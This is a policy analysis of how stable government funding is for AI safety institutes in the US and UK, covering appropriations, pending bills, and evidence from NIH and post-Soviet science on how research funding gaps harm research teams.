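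That award makes the flat appropriation a misleading measure of the institute's resources. The institute had $30 million available over fiscal 2024 and 2025, an average of $15 million a year. If it had spent the award by September 2025, its resources fell by about a third in 2026, although Congress had not cut anything. The cause would be the end of a one-time payment rather than political volatility, but a donor watching only the appropriation would still have missed the drop.

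### How Congress answered the proposed cuts

For fiscal 2026, the administration asked Congress to cut funding for NIST's laboratories by $150 million from the 2025 level. Congress cut it by $13.3 million, or 1.5%. The House approved the final package by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15, and the White House supported it despite having asked for something very different. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* examined five research agencies and found that Congress gave each of them more than the president had requested.

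Congress was late to rescue the agencies' funding. It ended a 43-day shutdown in the autumn of 2025 with a stopgap that ran to 30 January, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026), so agencies spent more than a quarter of the fiscal year without knowing their budgets, while the administration's proposal to cut them was still pending.

The Senate Commerce Committee announced a 21% increase for NIST, but funding for the agency's laboratories fell. NIST's total rose by $690.2 million from its 2025 level. Earmarks made up $663.2 million of that increase, and most of the rest went to building repairs.

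Earmarks matter even more in the 2027 figures. The administration again asked for deep cuts, including $114.7 million from laboratory funding. On 21 April Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than twenty other organisations, among them universities, software companies and AI safety groups, asked House appropriators to increase funding for NIST and the institute. On 13 May the House Appropriations Committee took up a bill that would give NIST $445.8 million more than the president had requested. Earmarks account for $274.6 million of that difference, and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centres that help small manufacturers, for another $175 million. The laboratories would get $725.4 million, $3.8 million less than the president requested.

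Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026) describes the House bill as giving NIST around $1 billion, a cut of $160 million. That figure matches the table when earmarks are excluded from both years. But it still includes manufacturing money, so it doesn't show how the laboratories' funding would change.

Congress's response to the 2026 request is a poor guide to what it will do for 2027. In January legislators rejected about nine-tenths of the proposed cut to NIST's laboratories, but four months later a House committee accepted the entire cut proposed for 2027. The Senate may restore some of the money. Its Appropriations Committee released a draft on 12 November. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), a summary of that draft, lists a total of $1.1 billion for NIST, with no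 separate figures for the laboratories or the institute.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) matters to AI safety because it funds university research. It was the largest federal funder of university computer and information science research in fiscal 2024, according to the House Science Committee's briefing. After Congress rejected a 57% cut for 2026, the administration asked for $4 billion for 2027, less than half of NSF's current $8.75 billion. The House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate draft $8.8 billion. That $1.8 billion difference is about 180 times the institute's annual budget, so ordinary bargaining over NSF's budget could affect academic AI safety research more than any decision about the institute.

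Congress kept NSF's funding steady in 2025, but that spring the foundation terminated more than a thousand existing grants that it considered out of line with its priorities. It named diversity and misinformation among the subjects it would no longer support, but did not name AI safety. In 2023 NSF and Coefficient Giving had launched Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme and one of the few federal grant programmes devoted to AI safety. NSF's budget totals do not separate AI safety from the rest of computer science, so it is unclear from them how much funding the field lost, if any.

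### Staff and spending behind a flat budget

NIST's laboratories had the same appropriation in 2024 and 2025, but the budget submission lists 2,675 laboratory positions for 2025 and 2,450 for 2026, a fall of 8%. Core measurement science lost the most positions, 120, while AI gained 12, rising from 81 to 93.

Those numbers count posts, not people, so they do not show how many staff the administration dismissed in 2025 and how many retired or resigned. NIST may also have deleted posts that had been empty for years. In 2025 the laboratories already employed the equivalent of only 2,218 full-time workers, 17% fewer than their number of posts, and the AI programme employed the equivalent of 67 for its 81 posts. By this measure, AI was as short of staff as the rest of NIST, even though it was an administration priority.

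NIST's appropriation for AI grew by 10% between 2025 and 2026, from $51 million to $56 million, while its planned spending grew by 83%. It obligated, or legally committed, only $38.2 million in 2025. For 2026 it planned to obligate $70 million, using unspent money from earlier years to cover the amount above its appropriation. NIST does not give the reason. The federal hiring freeze of 2025 is one plausible cause, but slow contracting or late approval of spending plans would have had the same effect.

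These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, so they do not prove that the institute itself fell behind, but they show how a political disruption can leave the appropriation unchanged. An administration can freeze hiring or delay a contract without asking Congress for a cut, and the unspent money can appear as growth in the following year's accounts. Obligations and staffing give donors better early warning than the appropriation, though NIST publishes them only once a year and does not report the institute's separately.

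A flat budget can also hide growth in staff. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy received $8 million in both 2025 and 2026, while its staff was due to grow from 24 to 33 full-time equivalents.

### What the larger request would pay for

The administration's 2027 request would more than double the institute's funding. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of new American and foreign AI systems to identify their capabilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay for research and for publishing evaluations of the most advanced models, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". NIST would add 34 positions, including AI evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive cyber operations.

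Funding those posts may not be enough to fill them. The submission budgets $169,279 a year for the most senior one. According to FedScoop, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants to recruit them for temporary tours of duty. That might attract stronger candidates, but the institute would regularly lose its most experienced testers.

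The request also shows that a budget increase does not guarantee more published reports. NIST promised that the extra money would double the number of evaluation reports published in 2027, from four to eight, and raise it to twelve a year from 2029. In June, two months after the request went to Congress, the administration stopped the institute from publishing assessments, though it was still asking for the money. If the halt lasts through 2027, NIST will miss even the target of four reports it set for that year without new money.

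Another policy in the same submission would tighten control over research that NIST funds elsewhere. NIST says it will follow new government-wide grant guidance, which bars recipients from using federal money to publish results unless a statute requires publication or an agency has approved it in advance. The stated purpose is to save money, since taxpayers would otherwise pay for the research, its publication and access to it. This is a reasonable complaint about academic publishers, but advance approval also lets officials refuse to pay for publishing findings they dislike.

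The phrase about American values also deserves some caution because it has no technical definition, so officials could use it to demand tests that suit the administration's quarrels with particular companies. An elected government may set research priorities, testing whether a model censors political speech is legitimate work, and the submission does not require staff to reach particular conclusions. But new money would make up about three-fifths of the institute's budget under the request, and if the institute used it to hire 34 people, it would find politically motivated demands harder to refuse than if it had stayed small.

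The administration has also quickly changed its view of the institute's purpose. In January 2026, Kratsios told the House science committee that the institute should focus on standards, according to MeriTalk. In April the administration requested money mainly for testing, and by July Kratsios was defending more resources by arguing that testing matters. The arrival of more dangerous models is a good reason for the change. Still, a team that hires standards experts one year and cyber specialists the next will have trouble building a long research programme, whatever its budget.

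### The bills and the deadline

Legislators from both parties want to write the institute into law, but none of the bills to do so had been enacted by early December 2026.

| Measure | What it would do for the institute | Position |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Codify it and authorize $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 | The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Codify it and authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029 | Sponsors released a discussion draft in June 2026 |
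| Future of AI Innovation Act | Give it a basis in statute | The 2024 bill cleared a Senate committee and lapsed in January 2025 |
| 2027 spending bill | Provide the actual money | House and Senate committee drafts differ |
| Current stopgap | Hold funding near the 2026 level | Expires on 11 December 2026 |

H.R. 9363 is the simplest of these and has met the least opposition. Its weakness is that it authorizes only $20 million, less than the $27 million the president has requested for 2027. Under House rules, a member can object to an appropriation that exceeds its authorization. The House often waives that rule, but a bill meant to secure the institute would still have given members an argument for limiting its funding. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the science committee, has promised to work on the figure, according to Roll Call. The bill also limits how many "critical technical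 experts" the institute may hire. Obernolte proposed removing that cap, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right number.

The Great American AI Act would provide for five times as much money but is far more controversial. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a text of nearly 270 pages that would also stop states from passing their own laws on developing the most advanced models. A legislator who supports the institute may well vote against the package to protect state laws. Obernolte told reporters in November that House Republicans hoped to pass the bill before the new Congress opens on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The Senate would have to agree in the same few weeks.

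The bipartisan partnership behind the draft is under strain. Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who led the draft with Obernolte, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, another AI bill they wrote together. Lau and colleagues report that she may advance it without him. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one.

Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. The timing is awkward for the institute but may not end its chances of getting a statute. The University of Washington expects Maria Cantwell, the lead sponsor of the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024, to chair the Senate Commerce Committee. That would put a long-standing supporter of the institute in charge of the committee that would write its statute.

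Democrats' new majorities will be at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Any codification law will therefore need Republican support and probably Trump's signature. Both are plausible for a narrow bill, since the committee vote on H.R. 9363 was unanimous and Kratsios has called codification an important part of the administration's AI agenda. Both are less likely if Democrats attach conditions on publication or independence, the protections that the events of 2026 make most valuable.

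The funding deadline comes earlier. The stopgap became law on 2 September and keeps funding largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026). As of mid-November, Susan Collins, the Maine Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, had not said whether the committee would meet to debate its drafts, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). Some Democrats want to settle the war in Iran before agreeing to a final funding deal. If Congress extends the stopgap to 31 March, the institute will have to wait at least half the fiscal year, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with AI, to receive an increase that the president and senior members of both parties say it needs.

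### How much a statute protects

Congress established NIST's Manufacturing Extension Partnership by law in 1988, but the statute did not deter the administration from requesting no money for it in 2026 and again in 2027. The administration also planned to remove all 89 of the NIST positions attached to the programme. Congress protected the programme by appropriating $175 million for 2026, forbidding any reduction in the number of active centres and directing at least 85% of the money to those centres.

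Those centres form a national network, so many legislators have a local reason to defend them. The institute is a small team without that kind of local support. Its supporters would have to defend it because they value its work or because AI companies ask them to, and relying on the companies it tests would give the institute a conflict of interest.

Research on US agencies suggests that legal design affects survival. For many years the standard study was Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), which found that 148 of 175 federal organisations that existed in 1923, or 85%, still existed in 1973. His method missed every agency created and abolished between those dates. David Lewis, a political scientist, corrected for this in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by using the US Government Manual to follow agencies from their creation. He found that 62% of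 those created between 1946 and 1997 had been terminated. Political turnover was one of the main causes, as agencies became more vulnerable when opponents of their founders gained power.

In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), Lewis found that agencies tended to last longer when Congress insulated them from the president, for instance by placing them outside the cabinet departments or giving their leaders fixed terms. Part of that difference may reflect politics rather than law, because legislators take more trouble to insulate agencies that they already intend to defend. The current bills would make the institute harder to abolish by writing it into statute, but they would leave it inside the Commerce Department, without much of the insulation that Lewis studied.

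Survival is also a crude measure of success. The institute has already outlived one change of party in the White House, but a director was removed after four days and publication halted. A statute could address those problems by giving the director a fixed term and requiring the institute to publish unclassified summaries of its tests. Officials who wanted to suppress a report would then have to break the law or find an exemption in it. The new restriction on paying for publication makes an exception for results that a statute requires. Appointees could still delay reports or classify more of them, but Congress and the courts would have a law to enforce.

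A statute of this kind cannot guarantee money, as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment shows. Congress created the office by law in 1972 to advise it on science and technology, under a board split equally between the two parties. The office cost a little over $20 million a year, about what H.R. 9363 would authorize for the institute. After Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections, they promised to cut Congress's own spending and withdrew the office's funding. It closed in September 1995, but Congress never repealed the law that created it.

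Unlike the institute, the office belonged to Congress, so no president could dismiss its director or edit its reports. This gave it more independence than any of the pending bills would give the institute. It closed anyway because a new majority in Congress did not want to pay for it. Its statute survives, so Congress could restart the office with an appropriation and no new law. House appropriators proposed $6 million for this in 2019, but Congress left the money out of the final spending law. Congress has relied instead on the Government Accountability Office, which resumed some of the work in 2002, seven years after the closure, when it began its own technology assessments. It expanded them in 2019.

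## Whether other governments are steadier

A funder worried about US government funding could rely on other governments instead of a private reserve. Britain's institute has several times the budget of the American one, and its publications are open to anyone. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have set up similar bodies, according to a New York Times report by Satariano and Mozur (2026), carried in Arabic by Asharq Al-Awsat. If several governments do the same work, a lapse in one may do little harm. But the others have to be fairly steady, or at least lapse at different times from the United States, and their institutes have to be able to do what the American one did.

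### The British institute under three prime ministers

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023, the year it hosted an international summit on the risks of AI. Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute. Jennings-Trace's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quotes an official assurance that the institute's work would not change.

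That was not quite accurate. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would leave bias and freedom of speech to other programmes in his department. It would also start a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and take a leading role in testing models from any country. But he was still concerned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The American task list of June 2025 mentioned covert, malicious behaviour only in adversaries' systems, so Britain's change of mandate affected alignment research less than America's did. The institute launched its largest alignment grant programme five months after the renaming.

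Andy Burnham, also of Labour, became prime minister in July 2026 and broke up the department that housed the institute. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that the institute moved to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of advanced models. By early September, however, the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release.

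The institute's leadership has changed too. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025. Henry de Zoete was director a year later. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung, who helped establish the institute, would step back from her full-time post as chief technology officer for personal reasons. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, is to lead the donor-funded organisation Resolution. This is a lot of turnover for a small body, but nothing on record resembles the White House's removal of Collin Burns after four days.

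Independence is the weakest part of the British record. The institute now belongs to the prime minister's own office, an even closer tie than the one that worried critics of the American institute in November. It does publish uncomfortable results. On 30 November Burnham asked it to release a letter that had briefed him on the growing risks, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reported that the letter warned of "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham wanted the public to hear this, but a prime minister who did not could withhold the next letter.

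Parliament has also had trouble getting answers. The Commons Business and Trade Committee asked in July to meet the institute and heard nothing definite until September, when staff proposed a date on which members were away. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to the director that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The reorganisation may explain the delay, but the committee needed the evidence to finish an inquiry.

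### British money and the American comparison

In 2025 the British government committed money for several years at once, which Congress did not do for the US institute. Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* lists £240 million for the UK institute in that year's spending review. Highways Magazine reports that the wider £2 billion AI settlement runs from 2026-27 to 2029-30. If the institute's share follows the same timetable, it averages £60 million a year and runs out in March 2030. The next general election is due by August 2029, so the money would last a few months beyond it, although a new government could revise the plan.

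| Date | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | £240 million | Spending review commitment, probably to March 2030 | Osborne Clarke |
| May 2026 | £360 million | Total public backing, with no stated period | Satariano and Mozur |
| 2026 | About £66 million | One year's budget | Mint |
| October 2026 | £120 million | Additional investment, with no stated period | HM Treasury |

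The annual figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*. The latest addition, £120 million, comes from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which gives no period for it, although it spreads new money for a separate AI economics institute over three years. If the £120 million were also spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year, an increase of about 60%. These figures do not give a budget for each year since 2023, and the staff numbers are even less precise. The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, while Satariano and Mozur put its whole staff at about 100 in May. It is therefore hard to tell how fast the institute has grown.

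Transformer puts British funding at almost six times American funding, and ABC News puts it at about eight times. The ratios differ because Transformer counts half of the $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which it calls a loan, and ABC News leaves the loan out. Transformer adds that half to the yearly appropriation, for an American total of about $15 million in 2026.

The British budget of £66 million is worth about $89 million at the exchange rate that Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* used in October. That is 5.9 times $15 million and 8.9 times $10 million. The $10 million figure is closer to one-ninth of the British budget than one-eighth, but a slightly weaker pound would account for the difference. Transformer's count also affects when the American institute's resources drop. If half of the loan was for 2026, the drop comes when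 the loan runs out in 2027, a year later than if the institute had spent everything by September 2025.

### The grant round that did not open

The Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, is the part of the British programme most like a philanthropic foundation. The UK government announced it in July 2025 with over £15 million in *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project also offered researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced a further £12 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

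The backers have not published a full breakdown of public and private money. Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funds contributed undisclosed amounts, as did public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. OpenAI's grant and the Amazon credits together come to at most £10.6 million, or 39% of the £27 million total if that total includes the credits. Counting the other companies and foundations could raise the private share. The programme therefore already depends heavily on private donors, even though it looks like evidence of steady government support.

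Demand far exceeded the available money. The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It promised a second round in the summer of 2026, and in March, in *Our priority research areas*, it still expected applications to reopen then. By August, *The Alignment Project* carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants.

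The institute gave no reason for changing its plan between March and August. The new prime minister took office and the department was broken up in that period, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a political cause. The institute may have wanted to see results from the first 60 projects, or to design a better scheme. The reason hardly matters to a research team that had prepared a proposal. Two months later the Treasury announced the extra £120 million, so a funder who followed the institute's total budget would have seen support growing while the main grant round for alignment was closed.

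### How much safety a second government adds

A second government, like a private backstop, helps most if its risks are separate from the first one's. Suppose two governments each have a 20% chance of a funding lapse in some period. If the lapses are independent, the chance of both is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

Now suppose a single event with a 10% chance of happening would make both governments lapse. If each government's total risk is still 20%, each must have an 11.1% chance of lapsing for its own reasons when that event does not happen. The chance that both lapse is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111², or about 11%, nearly three times as high as before.

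| Number of governments | Chance that all lapse, if independent | Chance that all lapse, with the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

Adding a third government greatly reduces the risk of losing all funding at once if each government's decisions are independent. It helps very little if a single event could make them all stop, because the risk can't fall below the probability of that event. The percentages are invented, and nobody has enough history to estimate the real ones, but a funder can still ask what might make several governments stop funding at the same time.

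American pressure may be one source of instability. In December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians joined a campaign urging the government to resist US pressure against strict AI regulation, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. There is little sign so far that such pressure has affected the institute's testing. Britain renamed its institute less than four weeks after Donald Trump took office, but Kyle attributed the new name to public expectations and national security. By late 2026 the two governments were diverging on AI regulation. Burnham called for international guardrails and independent checks on developers, while Trump had dismissed the need for any guardrail except a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

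Dependence on the same companies is a more serious link. The British institute cannot require companies to share their models, and a few American firms make the most advanced ones. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it published results six days after the company announced the model. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the report.

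If the leading companies decided that outside testing was too slow or too embarrassing, they could shut out both institutes at the same time. Washington could also shut out only the British institute. Export controls like those the Commerce Department put on Mythos and Fable could keep a model from a foreign tester unless officials made an exception.

A shift from safety to security has narrowed the mandates of both the British and American institutes. Britain removed bias from its institute's remit in February 2025, and the American institute's remit dropped advice on discrimination that June. A funder relying on the two institutes for work on bias would have lost both within four months, though Kyle's department kept some of that work elsewhere. Britain expanded its alignment research after renaming its institute, so the value of diversifying across governments has to be judged separately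 for each subject.

Canada and Australia add less protection than two separate governments might be expected to. Canada opened its institute in 2024 under Justin Trudeau and kept it under Mark Carney, whose AI minister publicly backed its part in the Alignment Project. Both leaders are Liberals, so the institute has not yet faced a change of party. Australia's institute is newer. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* describes an agreement for joint research and staff exchanges with the British institute. Both countries have kept "safety" in the name, so the turn to security is not universal, but their institutes have too short a record to compare on money, leadership, publication or independence. Both countries also fund alignment research through the British project, and they lost that channel when its second round failed to open.

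### What a foreign institute cannot do at home

The nationality of the institute matters little for published research. Transformer reports that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American one. Americans who use those models benefit from the British tests. The Alignment Project also pays for work at American universities. At Stanford, for example, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict, hoping to steer models towards safer behaviour.

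The British institute cannot replace the American one inside the US government. It works with Britain's cyber security centre and defence laboratory, and its priorities include crimes the Home Office wants to prevent. The two institutes have a memorandum on sharing research and testing, and Burnham has offered British expertise to other countries. But a US agency that receives a British report still needs people who can check it and turn it into advice, and a lapse would remove those people. Congress cannot summon a British director to explain why a test went unpublished, and British testers have no automatic place in the classified American process the June order created.

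The table's second and third rows do not apply to those functions. In the example, the chance that the United States loses them remains 20% no matter how many other countries have institutes. A donor could reasonably hold a smaller reserve for alignment grants or published tests because Britain pays for both, but that is no reason to hold less for work that has to happen in Washington.

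## What an interruption does to research

A government can restore a programme's budget after a lapse, but by then the people who did the work may have taken other jobs. The second premise of the case for a backstop, that lapses are harmful, depends largely on how often people leave. Suppose a ten-person team stops work for six months, losing five person-years. If three members never return and their posts stay empty for the next two years, the team loses another six person-years, more than it lost during the lapse itself.

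Nobody appears to have measured these losses in AI safety. The best evidence comes from American biomedical research, which relies heavily on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and from Soviet science after 1991.

### Staff who leave during a gap

Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, studied what happens to laboratory staff when NIH money arrives late. They linked universities' payment records to tax and earnings records to compare staff whose lab went more than 30 days without its grant with staff whose lab had no gap. In labs with a single R01, the NIH's standard research grant, a gap raised the probability that someone was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, a 40% increase. About half of these people appear to have left the country permanently. Staff who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their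 continuously funded peers.

Those figures imply that about 7.5% of staff would have stopped working in the country even without a funding gap, and that a gap caused another 3% to stop. A typical ten-person team would therefore lose less than one person to a gap, a modest loss unless gaps keep recurring. Labs with several grants showed no such effect, probably because they could pay people from another grant while they waited. Even a fairly small second source of money may therefore prevent departures that a late payment cannot reverse.

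In 2025 the NIH terminated grants as well as delaying them. *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,291 active grants that the agency ended early that year, withdrawing $2.45 billion. *Ginexi Written Testimony* (Ginexi, 2026) also includes suspensions and counts at least 5,468 grants by April 2026, with more than $450 million still missing after courts had ordered the agency to restore grants.

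The money often came back late or only in part. In a survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees by the news site Stat, 35% recovered all their funding after the initial cuts, 26% recovered some and 27% recovered none (Healthcare Brew, *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?*, 2026). More than a quarter of respondents had laid off lab members. Another 13% said their labs had lost researchers to other countries (Ostertag, *Fact of the Week*, 2026).

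The Boston Globe (2026) found that a third of the 367 NIH grantees who answered its survey in Massachusetts had laid off workers. Its pollster had emailed nearly 4,000 scientists, according to MassINC Polling Group's *MPG partners with The Boston Globe to survey NIH grantees in Massachusetts*, so about 9% answered. Surveys like this probably overstate the damage, because people who have lost money have more reason to reply. Tham and colleagues avoid this problem by using administrative records, but nobody has yet published a similar analysis of the 2025 terminations.

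### Unfinished projects, lost knowledge and wary partners

Long projects are harmed most when money stops halfway. Between the end of February and mid-August 2025, 383 of 11,008 NIH-funded clinical trials, with more than 74,000 people enrolled, lost their funding. CIDRAP, a news service at the University of Minnesota, reports that 36% of the affected trials had finished collecting data, while more than a third were still recruiting. A team with complete data can still publish if someone pays for the analysis, but one that has to stop recruiting may never have enough patients to answer its question, which would also waste the earlier spending.

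Interruptions can also damage trust. Anupam Jena, who worked on the trial study, told Axios that ending a trial breaks a commitment to its participants. CIDRAP's *NIH grant terminations had outsized effect on minority researchers, data suggest* (2026) reports on a survey of 941 investigators whose grants the NIH had terminated. The researchers at the University of California, San Diego who ran the survey warned that even a temporary stop-work order can undo years of building relationships with the communities being studied. This is plausible, but it is the researchers' judgement, not a survey finding.

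Tacit knowledge, the skills people learn through practice and seldom write down, is even harder to measure, but individual cases suggest how a lab can lose it. Sean Eddy, a computational biologist at Harvard, said in Michigan Public's *Researchers say the Trump administration is finding new ways to punish science* (2026) that losing his funding and team had set his lab back by a decade. At 60, he thinks this is "probably not recoverable". He would like a younger scientist to take over, but Harvard has a hiring freeze. The economist Ina Ganguli argues that universities recover much more easily from losing buildings than from losing people. In CASW's *Will cuts in science funding and immigration crackdowns spur a U.S. brain drain?*, she points out that Germany took at least half a century to regain its pre-war research output after the Nazis drove out Jewish scientists. Because that was persecution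 and exile on a vast scale, it gives an upper limit on the harm but is weak evidence about the effects of a lost budget.

Pierre Azoulay, Matthew Clancy, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat (2025) estimated the value of research that never happens by imagining an NIH with 40% less money. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used old peer review scores to find the grants that a smaller agency would have rejected between 1980 and 2007, then looked for recent drugs linked to those grants. More than half of the drugs approved since 2000 had such a link, according to MIT News.

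Most of those links are indirect. Particle.news' *Science Study Links Over Half of New Drugs to NIH Research* reports that 51.4% of 557 drugs cited research tied to the rejected grants, but only 2.5% had patents that acknowledged money from one. A citation doesn't prove that the drug needed the research, and another funder might have paid for that research. The study also models a permanently smaller agency, not one that stops and restarts. Still, many later drugs drew on work that reviewers had ranked in the bottom 40%, so a donor who rescues only the best-rated projects after a lapse could miss useful research.

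### Newcomers who choose other fields

Students and junior researchers have invested less in a field and can leave it more easily. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine soon after the changes of early 2025. Barely half said they were likely to stay in academia, 22 percentage points fewer than six months earlier, and the share likely to stay in the United States fell by 21 points. People often stay in jobs they have talked about leaving, and the actual departures that Tham and colleagues recorded were much rarer, although they followed a milder shock.

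Total funding can stay stable while openings for new people shrink. NIH funding for members of the American medical physicists' association was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, but *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* found that new awards and competitive renewals fell by 51%. Extensions of existing projects made up the difference. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that many universities have also admitted fewer doctoral students. Those cohorts will stay small even if funding recovers next year.

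A funding boom can make a later interruption more harmful. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then sharply slowed its growth. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (2009), Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen argue that the slowdown caused serious problems in the job market for scientists, especially younger ones. Labs had expanded and trained more people, who then had to compete for grants that were no longer growing in number.

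### Researchers who stay but change their work

Some of the damage does not show up in employment figures. *Science under Threat?* (2026) studied how economists reacted in 2025 to a list of words that could draw federal scrutiny to a grant. It found that economists at universities that depend more on federal money cut their use of those words in sensitive contexts, compared with economists at less dependent universities. About half of the decline came from papers whose central question concerned gender, race or the environment, so researchers seem to have changed both their topics and their wording. The effect extended to papers that acknowledged no federal funding. The economists' total output did not fall, so a count of papers would not have revealed the change.

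Private money can keep a researcher employed but change the purpose of the research. *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) linked grants to individual researchers at 22 universities with their patents, publications and later careers. Researchers who attract company money may differ from those who rely on federal grants, so the paper examined large, temporary cuts to federal funding in a researcher's narrow field, which the individual had not caused. A related analysis, *The Color of Money* (Babina, He and colleagues), found that private funding made up for a fall in the federal share. But researchers with more private funding were more likely to patent their work and to join an established company, and less likely to stay in academia or start a high-tech business.

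Philanthropic grants may not fully protect a lab from the loss of federal funding. In *Existential dread*, Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe (2026) asked physicists how changes in federal funding had affected their research. All 54 associate professors in the survey had grants from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, worth up to $1.3 million over five years. More than half of them still reported negative effects, and as a group they were gloomier than the students surveyed. One professor had lost two federal awards with up to 18 months left on each. The survey had no comparison group of professors without foundation money, so it cannot show how much the grants helped.

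### What Soros's grants did for Soviet scientists

In the early 1990s a private donor tried to prevent losses like these across an entire scientific system. The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 almost ended public funding for its science. Some scientists earned as little as $7 a month and others went unpaid. By 1993 universities had lost 35% of their researchers, although the Academy of Sciences, which did most basic research, had lost only 6.5%. Many leading scientists emigrated and thousands more left science, according to Dezhina and Graham (2002).

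In December 1992 the financier George Soros pledged $100 million over two years and created the International Science Foundation. Its first programme paid more than 26,000 scientists $500 each, about a year's salary. The payments came four months after the announcement because the programme used a simple rule instead of reviewing proposals. Applicants needed three articles in approved journals since 1988 and 1992 earnings of no more than $1,000. They also had to promise to spend most of 1993 on their research, though nobody checked whether they did. One chemist wrote to Soros that the money would make it possible to "survive at least during a year in science".

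The rule also made it possible to measure the grant's effect. Recipients had already published more than other scientists, so simply comparing the two groups would overstate that effect. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) instead used a regression discontinuity design, which compared scientists on either side of the eligibility date. For example, a physicist with one article from 1988 and two from 1992 would have qualified, but an otherwise identical physicist whose first article came out in 1987 would not. Whether an article came out in 1987 or 1988 is largely luck, so any later gap between the two groups is probably due to the grant.

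Many eligible scientists never applied, and errors in matching names made some ineligible scientists look like recipients. Crossing the cutoff therefore raised the share of scientists with a grant by only 15 percentage points. It also raised output by about 0.4 articles per scientist between 1994 and 1997. If the extra grants caused the whole increase, each grant produced 0.4 ÷ 0.15, or between two and three articles. The table gives Ganguli's more careful estimates, which allow for trends on each side of the cutoff.

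| Outcome | Scientists just below the cutoff | Added by the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Articles, 1994–1997 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Articles, 1998–2002 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Articles, 1994–2002 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Share still in science, 1998–2002 | 50% | 40 percentage points |

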